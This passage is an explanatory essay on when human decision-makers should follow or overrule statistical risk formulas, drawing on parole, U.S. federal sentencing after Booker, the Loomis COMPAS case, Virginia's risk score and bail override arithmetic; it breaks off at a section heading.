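# When machine predictions and human judgement conflict: who decides, and who answers for the decision

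## Formulas that recommend and rules that govern

Courts, welfare agencies, insurers, hospitals, lenders and employers all have to act on predictions about people: whether a defendant will come back for trial, how long a patient will need nursing care, whether a borrower will repay. Many use a statistical formula, usually a simple one that assigns points to a few facts about the person, such as age or past convictions. The total gives a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the outcome is. Researchers have compared such formulas with human experts for about a century, and on average the formulas do somewhat better. This result does not settle how much authority a formula should have over a particular case, when an official should overrule it, or who answers for the result. Most of the evidence concerns these simple formulas, so it is not evidence about the large AI models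 of 2026.

Suppose a prisoner comes up for parole, and a formula gives a 30% chance that he will commit another crime within two years of release. The three members of the parole board read his file, see the estimate and deny him parole. Legally, the decision is theirs because they signed the order, but the estimate may have partly determined it.

The 30% is a prediction, and somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a decision about whether to release him. With the same formula and the same facts, he stays in prison if the board holds everyone whose risk is above 25%, and goes home if it holds only those above 40%.

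The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let L be the harm when the board releases a man who then commits a crime, and H the harm when it holds a man who would have stayed out of trouble. For a prisoner with risk p, the expected harm is pL if the board releases him and (1 − p)H if it holds him, so holding him does less expected harm when p is greater than H/(H + L). A cut-off of 25% therefore treats the crime as three times as bad as the needless detention, and a cut-off of 40% treats it as 1.5 times as bad. No table of past cases contains that ratio. If the score is accurate, seventy of every hundred men with a 30% risk would have committed no crime, but the 25% cut-off keeps all hundred in prison. Whoever chose that cut-off, perhaps a manager or a statistician who never meets a prisoner, had decided part of this case before the board opened the file.

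### Five degrees of authority

How large a part depends on what the board may do with the output. The same 30% can carry very different weight:

1. Information: the number sits in the file with no advice attached, and the board makes of it what it likes.
2. Recommendation: the file reads "above the cut-off, do not release", and the board may accept or reject that.
3. Default: the man stays in unless a board member acts, or gives written reasons, to release him.
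4. Governing rule with exceptions: everyone above the cut-off stays in, and the board may depart from this only on a listed ground, such as terminal illness.
5. Automatic execution: a computer issues the refusal, and no board member sees the file.

A default and a governing rule can look alike to a prisoner. A board member can set aside a default for any reason she is willing to write down, but she can depart from a governing rule only for a reason the rule lists. Under automatic execution, the prisoner may still have a right of appeal, but nobody looks at his case until he uses it.

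A formula can move up this scale without any change in the law. Suppose the statute lets the board "consider" the score, and the board has a hundred files to finish by Friday. A member who overrides the score, which means departing from it in a particular case, has to explain her decision to the chair, while a member who follows it doesn't have to write anything. If she releases a man despite the score's warning and he robs a shop, the file will show that she was warned, but if she keeps him in, nobody will ever learn whether he would have committed another crime. Most members in that position will probably follow the score, which makes it the default in practice even though the statute only lets them consider it.

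Some decision-makers will also accept a machine's output without examining the file closely enough, a tendency called automation bias. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to software gradually lose expertise, which would leave them less able to disagree with it later. He reasons from other people's work and offers no field measurements, so his argument is a reason to check for this loss in a given office but doesn't prove that it has happened there. The override rate is limited evidence of how carefully people review recommendations, because a board that departs from its formula in 2% of cases may be rubber-stamping, or its members may simply agree with the formula.

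A prisoner notices the drift from recommendation to rule when he asks why he was refused parole. The board can tell him that his score was high, and the formula's designers can tell him that they only supplied a number. If neither has to explain the refusal, correct it or accept liability for it, there is an accountability gap.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a version of this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and you only need to know a driver's speed to tell whether they broke it. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, so someone has to judge what was reasonable given the fog, the traffic and the state of the road.

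In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) treats the difference as largely one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow points out that rules therefore tend to cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people trying to work out in advance what the law allows. But rules can fit particular cases badly. A driver doing 70 on an empty road at dawn breaks the 65 limit, while one doing 60 in thick fog does not.

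Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of how simple or complex a law is. A formula that weighs twenty facts about a prisoner is still a rule if the board must follow the total, because somebody fixed the weight of every fact before this prisoner applied. Using more facts makes the rule more detailed, which can make it look like individual attention. A recommendation instead leaves a standard in place ("release him if it is safe to do so") and gives the official one more thing to weigh.

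Officials who work under a standard may still follow rules of their own. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted small decision trees to the misdemeanour bail rulings of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The trees reproduced at least 85% of the rulings for 17 of the magistrates, but only after the team set aside the roughly 18% of cases that no good simple tree could explain. Rulings by the same magistrate on similar cases matched 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for rulings by different magistrates.

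### Meehl's comparison

The case for giving formulas more authority began with parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find out which facts about a prisoner were associated with success after release. He chose 21, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Recht reports that one of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then used the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board to compare his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. He counted ten or more favourable factors as a prediction of success.

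| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum produced a forecast for every man. The sum did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column and clearly better than the worse one. But the 51% means that about half of the men the sum marked as likely violators did not violate their parole.

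The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this study and others like it in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction "clinical" if an expert reached it by informal judgement, and "statistical" if it came from a fixed procedure based on how often things had happened in the past. He compared the two only where there was a short list of possible outcomes and both methods used the same information, and he thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. The book's twenty comparisons covered matters such as academic results, recovery after electroshock therapy and parole violation. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, the experts did better in at most one of them, and the formula matched or beat them in the rest.

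Later reviews found the same pattern across more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method substantially outperformed the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the two performed about equally well in most of the others. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. According to Recht's summary, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured the clinicians.

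The formulas' lead is consistent but small. In a 2024 article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that in the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. At those rates, a formula would make 5,000 fewer mistakes over 100,000 decisions, which is a good reason for an agency to want one. But it would still be wrong in about a quarter of cases, so its lead is a much weaker reason to treat its output as final for one prisoner.

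Some outcomes are barely predictable. Sunstein describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams received detailed data on thousands of families from a child's birth to age nine and tried to predict the family's circumstances and the child's outcomes at age fifteen. For single events, such as whether the main caregiver had been laid off, the forecasts were only slightly better than chance. A formula could predict such events better than every human expert and still provide almost no basis for action.

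### What "statistically better" means

A formula is statistically better than human judgement if it makes fewer errors on average when predicting a measured outcome in a given population.

Recht thinks that judging forecasts by their average score explains most of Meehl's result. Suppose that 30% of a group of people with identical recorded facts reoffend. Anyone who works only from those facts must give every member of the group the same forecast, and the forecast that scores best on average depends only on that 30% rate and the scoring method. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crime as 1 and no crime as 0. For this group, a forecast of 0.3 gets an average penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25, and a forecast of no crime gets 0.30. Once everybody agrees to judge forecasters by such averages, the winner will be whoever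 estimates the group rates most closely, which is what statistical formulas are designed to do. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method.

The argument is sound but narrower than it seems. It describes the best possible rule, calculated from the true rates. An actual formula uses rates estimated from old cases, perhaps with missing data or badly chosen factors, and the population then changes. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years. The argument also assumes that the human has no private information, meaning facts she knows about the case that the formula doesn't take into account.

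The measured outcome is narrower than the purpose of the decision. A parole board may want to reward a man for finishing a trade course, or give some weight to his children. If the formula predicts only new offences, the comparison leaves out those other aims, and a board that pursues them will look inaccurate. Even a plain count of right and wrong forecasts involves a value judgement, because it treats a needless detention and a new crime as equally bad. That amounts to detaining people only when their risk of a new offence is above 50%.

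The psychologist Gordon Allport also objected in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes, that an average doesn't show what will happen to one individual. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so; he will or he won't, and the causes lie in the pattern of his own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the natural reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either.

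Hill seems right about forecasting. The parole board cannot see the hidden causes that the formula misses, and a member who trusts her experience is relying on frequencies she has never written down. I think Allport's complaint still holds as a point about how people are treated rather than about accuracy.

 A man whom the board holds because of what similar men did can fairly ask whether anyone looked at him.

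### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about his should lower the forecast to nearly zero. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

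The broken-leg example is persuasive because it requires so little judgement. Anyone can check for a plaster cast, and everyone agrees that a person wearing one is unlikely to go to the cinema that evening. A parole board member's impression that a prisoner is sincere is much weaker evidence. She meets prisoners who seem sincere every week, and she may have no record of what they did after release.

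Meehl's answer to her was to start keeping a record. When a clinician protested that a case was different, or that he was surer this time, Meehl wanted to know how often such guesses had come true. If they did worse than the actuarial table, he advised ignoring them: "always the actuary will have the final word."

The danger is that people find too many "broken legs", exceptions that seem to justify overruling the formula. Behavioral Scientist describes this habit in psychiatric diagnosis and in chess, where players spoil strong positions by overruling their program. It also describes an experiment in which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues paid volunteers for accurate predictions of how well MBA students would do. The volunteers had seen a model's answers to practice questions, which were generally far better than their own. Most still declined to use the model and earned less as a result.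 The researchers suggested that the volunteers dwelt on the model's stupid-looking mistakes far more than on their own, more regular ones.

The volunteers in that experiment had no decisive fact, such as a plaster cast, to justify overruling the formula. Judges and doctors sometimes do, so the experiment is only modest evidence about them. Whether they should have the power to override depends on how their good overrides compare with their bad ones. Researchers have tried to count both in bail courts.

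## Criminal sentencing in the United States, where a binding formula became advisory

Bail is a good place to count overrides because the judge has a fairly narrow question to answer. Federal sentencing offers evidence about what happens when a binding rule becomes a recommendation. From 1987 to 2005, a formula called the Federal Sentencing Guidelines bound federal judges to a narrow range of months in prison. Then the Supreme Court kept the formula but made it advisory. The same courts went on sentencing people for much the same crimes, so this is about as close as a legal system comes to testing the effect of such a change.

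The Guidelines convert facts about a defendant's crime and record into a punishment, but do not predict what he will do. Courts sentenced 61,678 people under them in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. Some states also give sentencing judges a risk score, which does predict what a defendant will do. This raises the further question of whether a court may hold other people's behaviour against him.

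### From a bank robbery to a range of months

The formula needs two inputs: an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI. The judge uses them to look up a sentencing range, in months, in a table. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency within the judiciary that writes the Guidelines, gives an invented example in *Federal Sentencing* (2025). A man robs a bank of $25,000 with a toy gun, having recruited a minor to drive the getaway car. The bank later gets the money back, and the man pleads guilty.

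| Fact | Change in level | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | starts at 20 | 20 |
| The money belonged to a financial institution | +2 | 22 |
| He brandished a "dangerous weapon", which includes a realistic toy | +3 | 25 |
| The loss was between $20,000 and $95,000 | +1 | 26 |
| He recruited and directed an accomplice | +2 | 28 |
| The accomplice was a minor | +2 | 30 |
| He accepted responsibility with a timely guilty plea | −3 | 27 |

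His record includes an assault conviction, which is too old to count. A short sentence for drug trafficking adds one point, and robbing the bank while on probation for that offence adds two more. Three points put him in category II. The guideline range for level 27 and category II is 78 to 97 months, while the robbery statute allows any term from no prison time to 240 months.

Other cells in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) show how much each input matters. The same man would face 70 to 87 months with a clean record, and 130 to 162 in the highest criminal history category. If he had gone to trial and lost the three-level reduction, his range would have been 108 to 135. These figures come from the November 2025 manual. The Commission has voted to adjust its money tables for inflation from 1 November 2026 (Resch, 2026, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*), so the number of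 levels added for the $25,000 may change.

### Why Congress made the range binding

Before 1987, a federal judge could choose any sentence within the wide limits of the statute, and a parole commission later decided when the prisoner went home. Defendants often served only about a third of the announced sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) lists three things Congress wanted from the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The first was honesty, meaning that defendants would serve roughly the sentence announced, so Congress abolished federal parole. Congress also wanted different judges to give similar offenders similar sentences, and it wanted longer sentences for worse crimes. The Act limited the width of each sentencing range, so that the top could exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

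The Commission started from past sentencing practice rather than from a theory of the right punishments. It analysed 10,000 presentence investigations, the background reports that probation officers write for judges. It then departed from past practice where Congress had raised penalties, or where judges had punished economic crime more lightly than comparable conduct. So a range was roughly the average of what many judges had done, with these corrections. Binding every judge to such an average reduces the differences between their sentences, even if the average is too harsh or too lenient.

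Uniformity and proportionality conflicted. If all robberies share one category, a robber who passes a note to a bank teller gets the same sentencing range as one who shoots her. If the Commission adds a category for every variation, courts have to make many more findings, and two courts may classify the same facts differently. The Commission recognised that so much detail could bring back the disparity the formula was supposed to remove.

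The law also let a judge "depart" from the range if she found a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree, not adequately taken into consideration" by the Commission. This exception resembles Meehl's broken-leg case. The judge had to state her reasons, and an appeal court could review them. The Commission planned to read those reasons and revise the Guidelines where judges kept finding the same gap. It ruled out some grounds for departure altogether, including race, sex and a lack of guidance in childhood.

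But a binding formula gives power to whoever supplies its inputs. Judges could seldom change a result they disliked, but prosecutors could often change it by adding or dropping charges. The Commission acknowledged this influence and tried to limit it. For example, three counts of selling 100 grams of heroin lead to the same sentencing range as one count of selling 300 grams. The Commission could do less about charges for which Congress has fixed a minimum prison term.

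### How Booker made it advisory

The bank robber's toy gun illustrates the constitutional problem. Suppose the indictment never mentions a weapon, and he pleads guilty to plain robbery. The judge then finds, on the balance of probabilities, that he waved a toy gun. He would otherwise have been at level 24, with a range of 57 to 71 months, but the finding raises the range to 78 to 97 months. The judge must now give him at least seven months more than the top of the lower range, because of a fact that no jury considered.

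In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, apart from a past conviction, must be proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt unless the defendant admits it. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), it applied this reasoning to the Guidelines. The Court struck out the words that made the range mandatory, rather than sending all the extra facts to juries. This gave judges more power over sentences, even though the complaint had been that they had too much power over facts. Judges still find those facts on the balance of probabilities.

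Since *Booker*, a judge must still calculate the range correctly and begin from it. She then considers a list of statutory factors, including the defendant's history and the need to avoid unwarranted disparity, and chooses a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. If she goes outside the range, she must record specific reasons on a form. The range is therefore something between a recommendation and a default. She may reject it on grounds that the Guidelines never mention, but she has to explain why the range was wrong only if she rejects it. The Commission can read the form, but courts in most districts seal it from the public.

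### What happened to sentences

Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Over several hundred cases, the judges in one courthouse should therefore get about the same mix of crimes and defendants, so any difference in their average sentences comes from the judges. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this method to estimate that the expected gap between two typical judges fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, just before the Guidelines began to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in the early years of the binding range.

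The economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang studied the change from binding to advisory Guidelines in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014). She linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. While the Guidelines were binding, a defendant assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than roughly five in six colleagues) got about three extra months. After *Booker* and the Supreme Court decisions of 2007 that loosened appeal courts' control over sentences, the difference was about six months. Judges appointed after *Booker* also followed the Guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the binding version, who seem to have kept following them out of habit.

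Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, this is good evidence that the binding range had kept their sentences similar. It also counts against the most favourable account of judges' new freedom, that they used it only to recognise unusual facts. Those facts would have turned up about equally often in each caseload, so judges' average sentences would probably not have drifted apart much.

More variation between judges does not prove that sentences got worse. The binding Guidelines had treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most crack defendants were Black. Judges who followed that ratio were consistent with one another, but the ratio was very hard to defend. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed judges to give a shorter sentence because they disagreed with the ratio. Only some judges did so, which increased disparity between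 judges but improved some sentences.

Researchers disagree about how much racial gaps in sentence length widened after *Booker*. In a 2012 report to Congress, the Sentencing Commission found that in the years after the 2007 decisions Black men received sentences nearly 20% longer than those of similar white men, a wider gap than before *Booker*. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang estimated that the gap between Black and white defendants grew by a smaller amount after *Booker*, almost two months or about 4% of the average sentence, and found that it was larger among judges appointed after the decision.

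Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi dispute that *Booker* widened the gap. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), they object that most studies compare defendants who have the same Guidelines range, although that range depends on earlier choices by prosecutors. Suppose a Black and a white defendant commit the same crime, and the prosecutor charges only the Black defendant with an offence that carries a ten-year minimum. A study that compares people facing the same range will not compare these two with each other, so it will miss the disparity. Starr and Rehavi instead followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for a break in the trend at the date of *Booker*. They found a persistent unexplained gap but no evidence that it had grown. In a companion study, they estimated that gap at almost 10% for people arrested for the same crimes and traced most of it to prosecutors' initial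 charging decisions.

Their method seems better suited to measuring total disparity, because it includes the charging stage. But looking for a sudden change at one date can miss a gradual one, such as the arrival of new judges that Yang describes. The finding on differences between judges is much firmer than any finding on race. If charging explains most of the racial gap, making the sentencing range binding again would leave most of the gap in place, and might enlarge it by giving the charge more weight.

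### The 2025 change to departures

After *Booker*, a judge could sentence outside the range through a departure, on a ground that the Commission's manual recognised, or through a "variance", based directly on the statutory factors. A variance needed no support in the manual, and in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the rule requiring advance notice of a departure does not cover variances. Judges used departures less and less over time.

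The Commission removed departures and its policy statements on defendants' personal characteristics from the manual, effective 1 November 2025. Judges now take two steps instead of three. They calculate the range, then weigh the statutory factors. The Commission kept two provisions for lower sentences that require a government motion, one for defendants who help to prosecute someone else and one for those who join a fast-track plea programme. Together these provisions account for nearly a fifth of federal cases.

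The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) describes the change as "outcome neutral". A judge who would once have departed because, for instance, a fraud caused severe emotional harm can rely on the same fact for a variance. The prediction is plausible because judges have lost no power, but it still has to be checked against sentences imposed since November 2025. The manual no longer contains a working list of recognised exceptions, although the Commission has preserved the old provisions in an appendix. Judges once needed an approved ground to override the range, but they may now treat it as a starting point and sentence outside it for any lawful reason they can explain.

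Congress told the Commission that education, job skills, employment, family ties and community ties are generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison or a longer term. The calculated range therefore leaves them out, though a judge may consider them afterwards. Designers of risk scores, by contrast, often include such facts in the formula.

### Loomis and the secret score

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the rest, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

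The presentence report came with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record and an interview. Some of its questions concern friends, school grades and how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report included a warning that courts should not use COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five of supervision.

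Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. The company treats the program's weights as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate. The score rested on data about groups, so it denied him an individualised sentence. The program also factored in his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis had seen his own answers and the resulting scores, and that outside studies had tested the program's accuracy. It found that his sentence was individualised because the score was only one of several considerations. It also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored sex would produce inaccurate scores for both.

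The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. It forbade them to use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long. The score may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report containing a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

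- The company has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
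- Its designers made it for corrections officials' decisions after sentencing, not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. If a judge uses the score, as permitted, to decide that a man would be unsafe in the community, the usual alternative is prison. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said that judges may find the instructions difficult to follow because, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum or non-prison sentence much less likely.

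### Can anyone check that a score was "not determinative"?

Whether the COMPAS score determined Loomis's sentence depends on what the judge would have done without it. The judge later said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence anyway. He may well have been right, but nobody else could verify this, and a judge who had seen "high risk" three times before deciding may not know how much those ratings affected him.

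Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* would require the sentencing judge to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool on the record, covering its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. An appeal court could then identify a judge who cites only the score or relies on an obviously bad reason, but not one who starts from the score and then finds respectable reasons for the same conclusion. Abrahamson also complained that her court got few answers when it asked both sides how COMPAS worked.

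An outsider can better judge whether a score affects sentences by comparing many cases. If defendants just above a cut-off get longer sentences than nearly identical defendants just below it, the score is changing sentences. This comparison cannot show whether the score changed the sentence in a particular case, such as Loomis's.

The test itself is also flawed, because a court has no reason to buy COMPAS for sentencing unless the program changes some sentences. In those cases the judge would have decided differently without it, so in the ordinary sense it determined the result. The Wisconsin court seems to have meant only that the score must never be a sufficient reason by itself. A judge can satisfy that rule by listing two other reasons, even if the sentence would have been different without the score.

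A court that wanted better evidence of how risk scores affect sentences could have judges write down a provisional sentence before they open the risk report, and then record any change. The provisional sentence would still depend on everything else in the file, but the court could see the effect of the score.

### Virginia's risk score

Virginia introduced a risk score into felony sentencing in 2003. Its legislature mainly wanted to send fewer low-risk people to prison, so a low score came with a recommendation for an alternative such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated how sentences and reoffending changed after the score was introduced.

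In the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the two changes roughly offset each other. The researchers detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety.

Part of the explanation is that judges often departed from the recommendations, and in predictable ways. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, lists the Virginia study among those that found high rates of override. Age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when a judge would depart. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences than the score suggested, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The longer sentences are consistent with bias by judges, though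 they could also reflect facts missing from the data.

Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a nineteen-year-old seems less culpable than a forty-year-old who did the same thing. Stevenson and Doleac think this conflict partly explains why the score failed to reduce reoffending. A judge who gives a high-risk teenager a lenient sentence may therefore be showing mercy rather than misjudging the risk.

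Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. These results are close to what the legislature had asked for. The estimate is tentative because nobody can observe what imprisoned people would have done outside. The researchers assumed these people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous members of each score group, for reasons not recorded in the data, the true rise in reoffending would be larger.

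Judges in Virginia do not seem to have developed automation bias, as they appeared to use the scores less over time. This evidence comes from one state and one fairly simple formula, but it does show that a recommendation can lose authority as well as gain it, and that a legislature cannot assume judges with other aims will carry out the one it chose.

### The right to be judged as an individual

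Loomis's complaint about group data has wide appeal. Set out step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. The state may lengthen a person's punishment only for reasons that concern him.
2. His risk score is high because other people who shared his recorded characteristics reoffended.
3. What other people did does not concern him.
4. A court that gives him a longer sentence because of the score is therefore punishing him for what others did.
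5. So he has a right to a sentence that no such score affects.

The usual objection to the third premise is that human judges generalise too. Bradford Hill answered Allport in much the same way. A judge who sees four burglary convictions and expects a fifth is relying on what she believes about other burglars. The Wisconsin court's warning that COMPAS identifies risky groups rather than risky individuals applies equally to her. If judges may never consider other people's behaviour, they have to give up their own forecasts as well as the program's.

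Someone could consistently accept that consequence and say that courts should punish people only for what they have done. But that is an objection to prediction in sentencing, and adopting it would require changing federal law, which lists protecting the public among the purposes of a sentence.

A formula may give weight to more of a defendant's circumstances than a busy judge does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of trademark disputes in which federal judges said they were applying tests with up to thirteen factors, but only two factors seemed to affect the outcome.

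The reply therefore defeats the claim that using statistics is wrong in itself. It does not show that a risk score treats a defendant fairly, because the choice of characteristics matters too. A defendant can avoid a burglary conviction by not committing burglary, but he could not have prevented his parents' separation, which the fuller COMPAS questionnaire covers, and he had little reason to expect that his school grades would count towards a prison term. Because imprisonment is such a heavy burden, the state should give people a fair chance to avoid it through their own choices. It is equally unfair for a judge to hold the same background against him without saying so.

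Sex is a harder case. A score that includes it gives a man a higher estimate than a woman with an identical record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that leaving it out may overestimate women's risk, and a woman may then spend longer in prison because of how men behave. The federal Guidelines must be neutral as to sex, while the Wisconsin court accepted its use for the sake of accuracy, and better data will not settle which of them is right.

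A defendant also still has a good claim to be heard on facts that the score omits. Such facts may matter a good deal, because risk scores are often wrong. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. In the larger studies of sentencing tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, it ranged from 57% to 75%. Even at the top of that range, the score puts one pair in four in the wrong order. That is a reason to let the defendant show the judge that he has stopped drinking or moved away from his old friends, and to require her to consider it, though she might not order the pairs any better than the score does.

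Finally, a defendant needs to be able to answer the case against him. If a judge tells him that his four burglaries make him dangerous, he can reply that two of them belong on his brother's record. Loomis could check his own answers but could not learn how much each one had counted toward his risk score. A simple points table in the presentence report would have met that objection and still let the court use statistics.

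## Bail hearings and the test of when an override improves the decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment or regular phone calls, or set cash bail, a deposit that he forfeits if he fails to appear. If he can't raise the money, he stays in jail. He has not been convicted, so she is not supposed to punish him. Virginia's judges showed young offenders mercy, which made their overrides hard to assess, but such mercy has little place in a bail decision.

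The law often narrows a bail judge's task to a forecast. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk that he will miss a court date or that the police will arrest him again before the case ends. The paper calls either event pretrial misconduct. Both go on record within months, so researchers can check a judge's forecasts far more easily than they can check whether a sentence was just. The record is still imperfect, because a new arrest depends partly on where the police patrol.

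### A test for overriding

Suppose a formula recommends jail for a defendant. The judge can see that recommendation, along with everything else she knows about him. Let q be the probability, given all of it, that the recommendation is wrong. Two costs matter. C_a is the cost of leaving the formula's error in place, and C_b is the cost of the error she creates if she overrides a recommendation that was right. As with the parole cut-off, she compares the expected costs: qC_a for following the formula and (1 − q)C_b for overriding it. Overriding is better when

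q > C_b / (C_a + C_b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so she should override only when the formula is more likely wrong than right about this man. If the formula is right in 80% of cases, she starts from a 20% chance that it is wrong and needs evidence strong enough to raise that above 50%. A broken-leg case easily provides such evidence, but a vague bad feeling about a defendant probably doesn't.

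A hypothetical formula makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. A judge overrides it in 100 of those cases, and the formula was wrong in 35 of the 100.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 200 |
| Errors the judge corrected | −35 |
| New errors the judge made | +65 |
| Formula with her overrides | 230 |

The judge is better than chance at spotting the formula's mistakes. Of the 100 recommendations she reversed, 35 were wrong, compared with about 20 if she had picked cases at random. But the other 65 were right, so the court ends up with 30 more errors than if she had followed the formula every time.

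She could do better by overriding less often. Suppose 20 of her overrides were based on a solid fact that the formula left out, and 16 of those were correct. The other 80 were based on her impressions, and 19 were correct. If she had made only the first 20, the total would have fallen to 188. Her average doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of override, which is why the test applies to each case rather than to a judge's whole record.

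The answer also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose all 100 overrides released people whom the formula would have jailed, and that a needless detention is twice as bad as an episode of misconduct. The threshold falls to one-third, and the judge's 35% hit rate is above it. If each episode of misconduct counts as one unit of harm, her overrides prevented 70 units and caused 65, so they did slightly more good than harm even though errors rose from 200 to 230. If the 100 overrides had instead jailed people whom the formula would have released, the threshold would be two-thirds, and they would have prevented 35 units of harm and caused 130.

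Sometimes a judge accepts a formula's risk estimate but overrides its recommendation because she weighs the possible errors differently. Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk of misconduct, and the formula uses the 25% cut-off from the parole example, which is based on misconduct being three times as bad as needless detention. The formula recommends jail. The judge thinks misconduct is only 1.5 times as bad, so she overrides that recommendation when the chance that jail would be needless is above 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%. Here the chance is 70%, so she releases him. A colleague who uses the same ratio as the formula has a threshold of 75% and keeps him in jail.

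The two judges agree on what the man is likely to do but disagree about the cut-off, so better data about him would not settle this disagreement. A legislature or a court's rules could set one cut-off for everybody. If each judge chooses their own, a defendant's freedom depends on who is on duty, just as sentences came to depend more on the judge after *Booker*. An evaluation of overrides therefore has to separate judges who forecast badly from those who forecast well but weigh the errors differently.

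### The outcomes nobody sees

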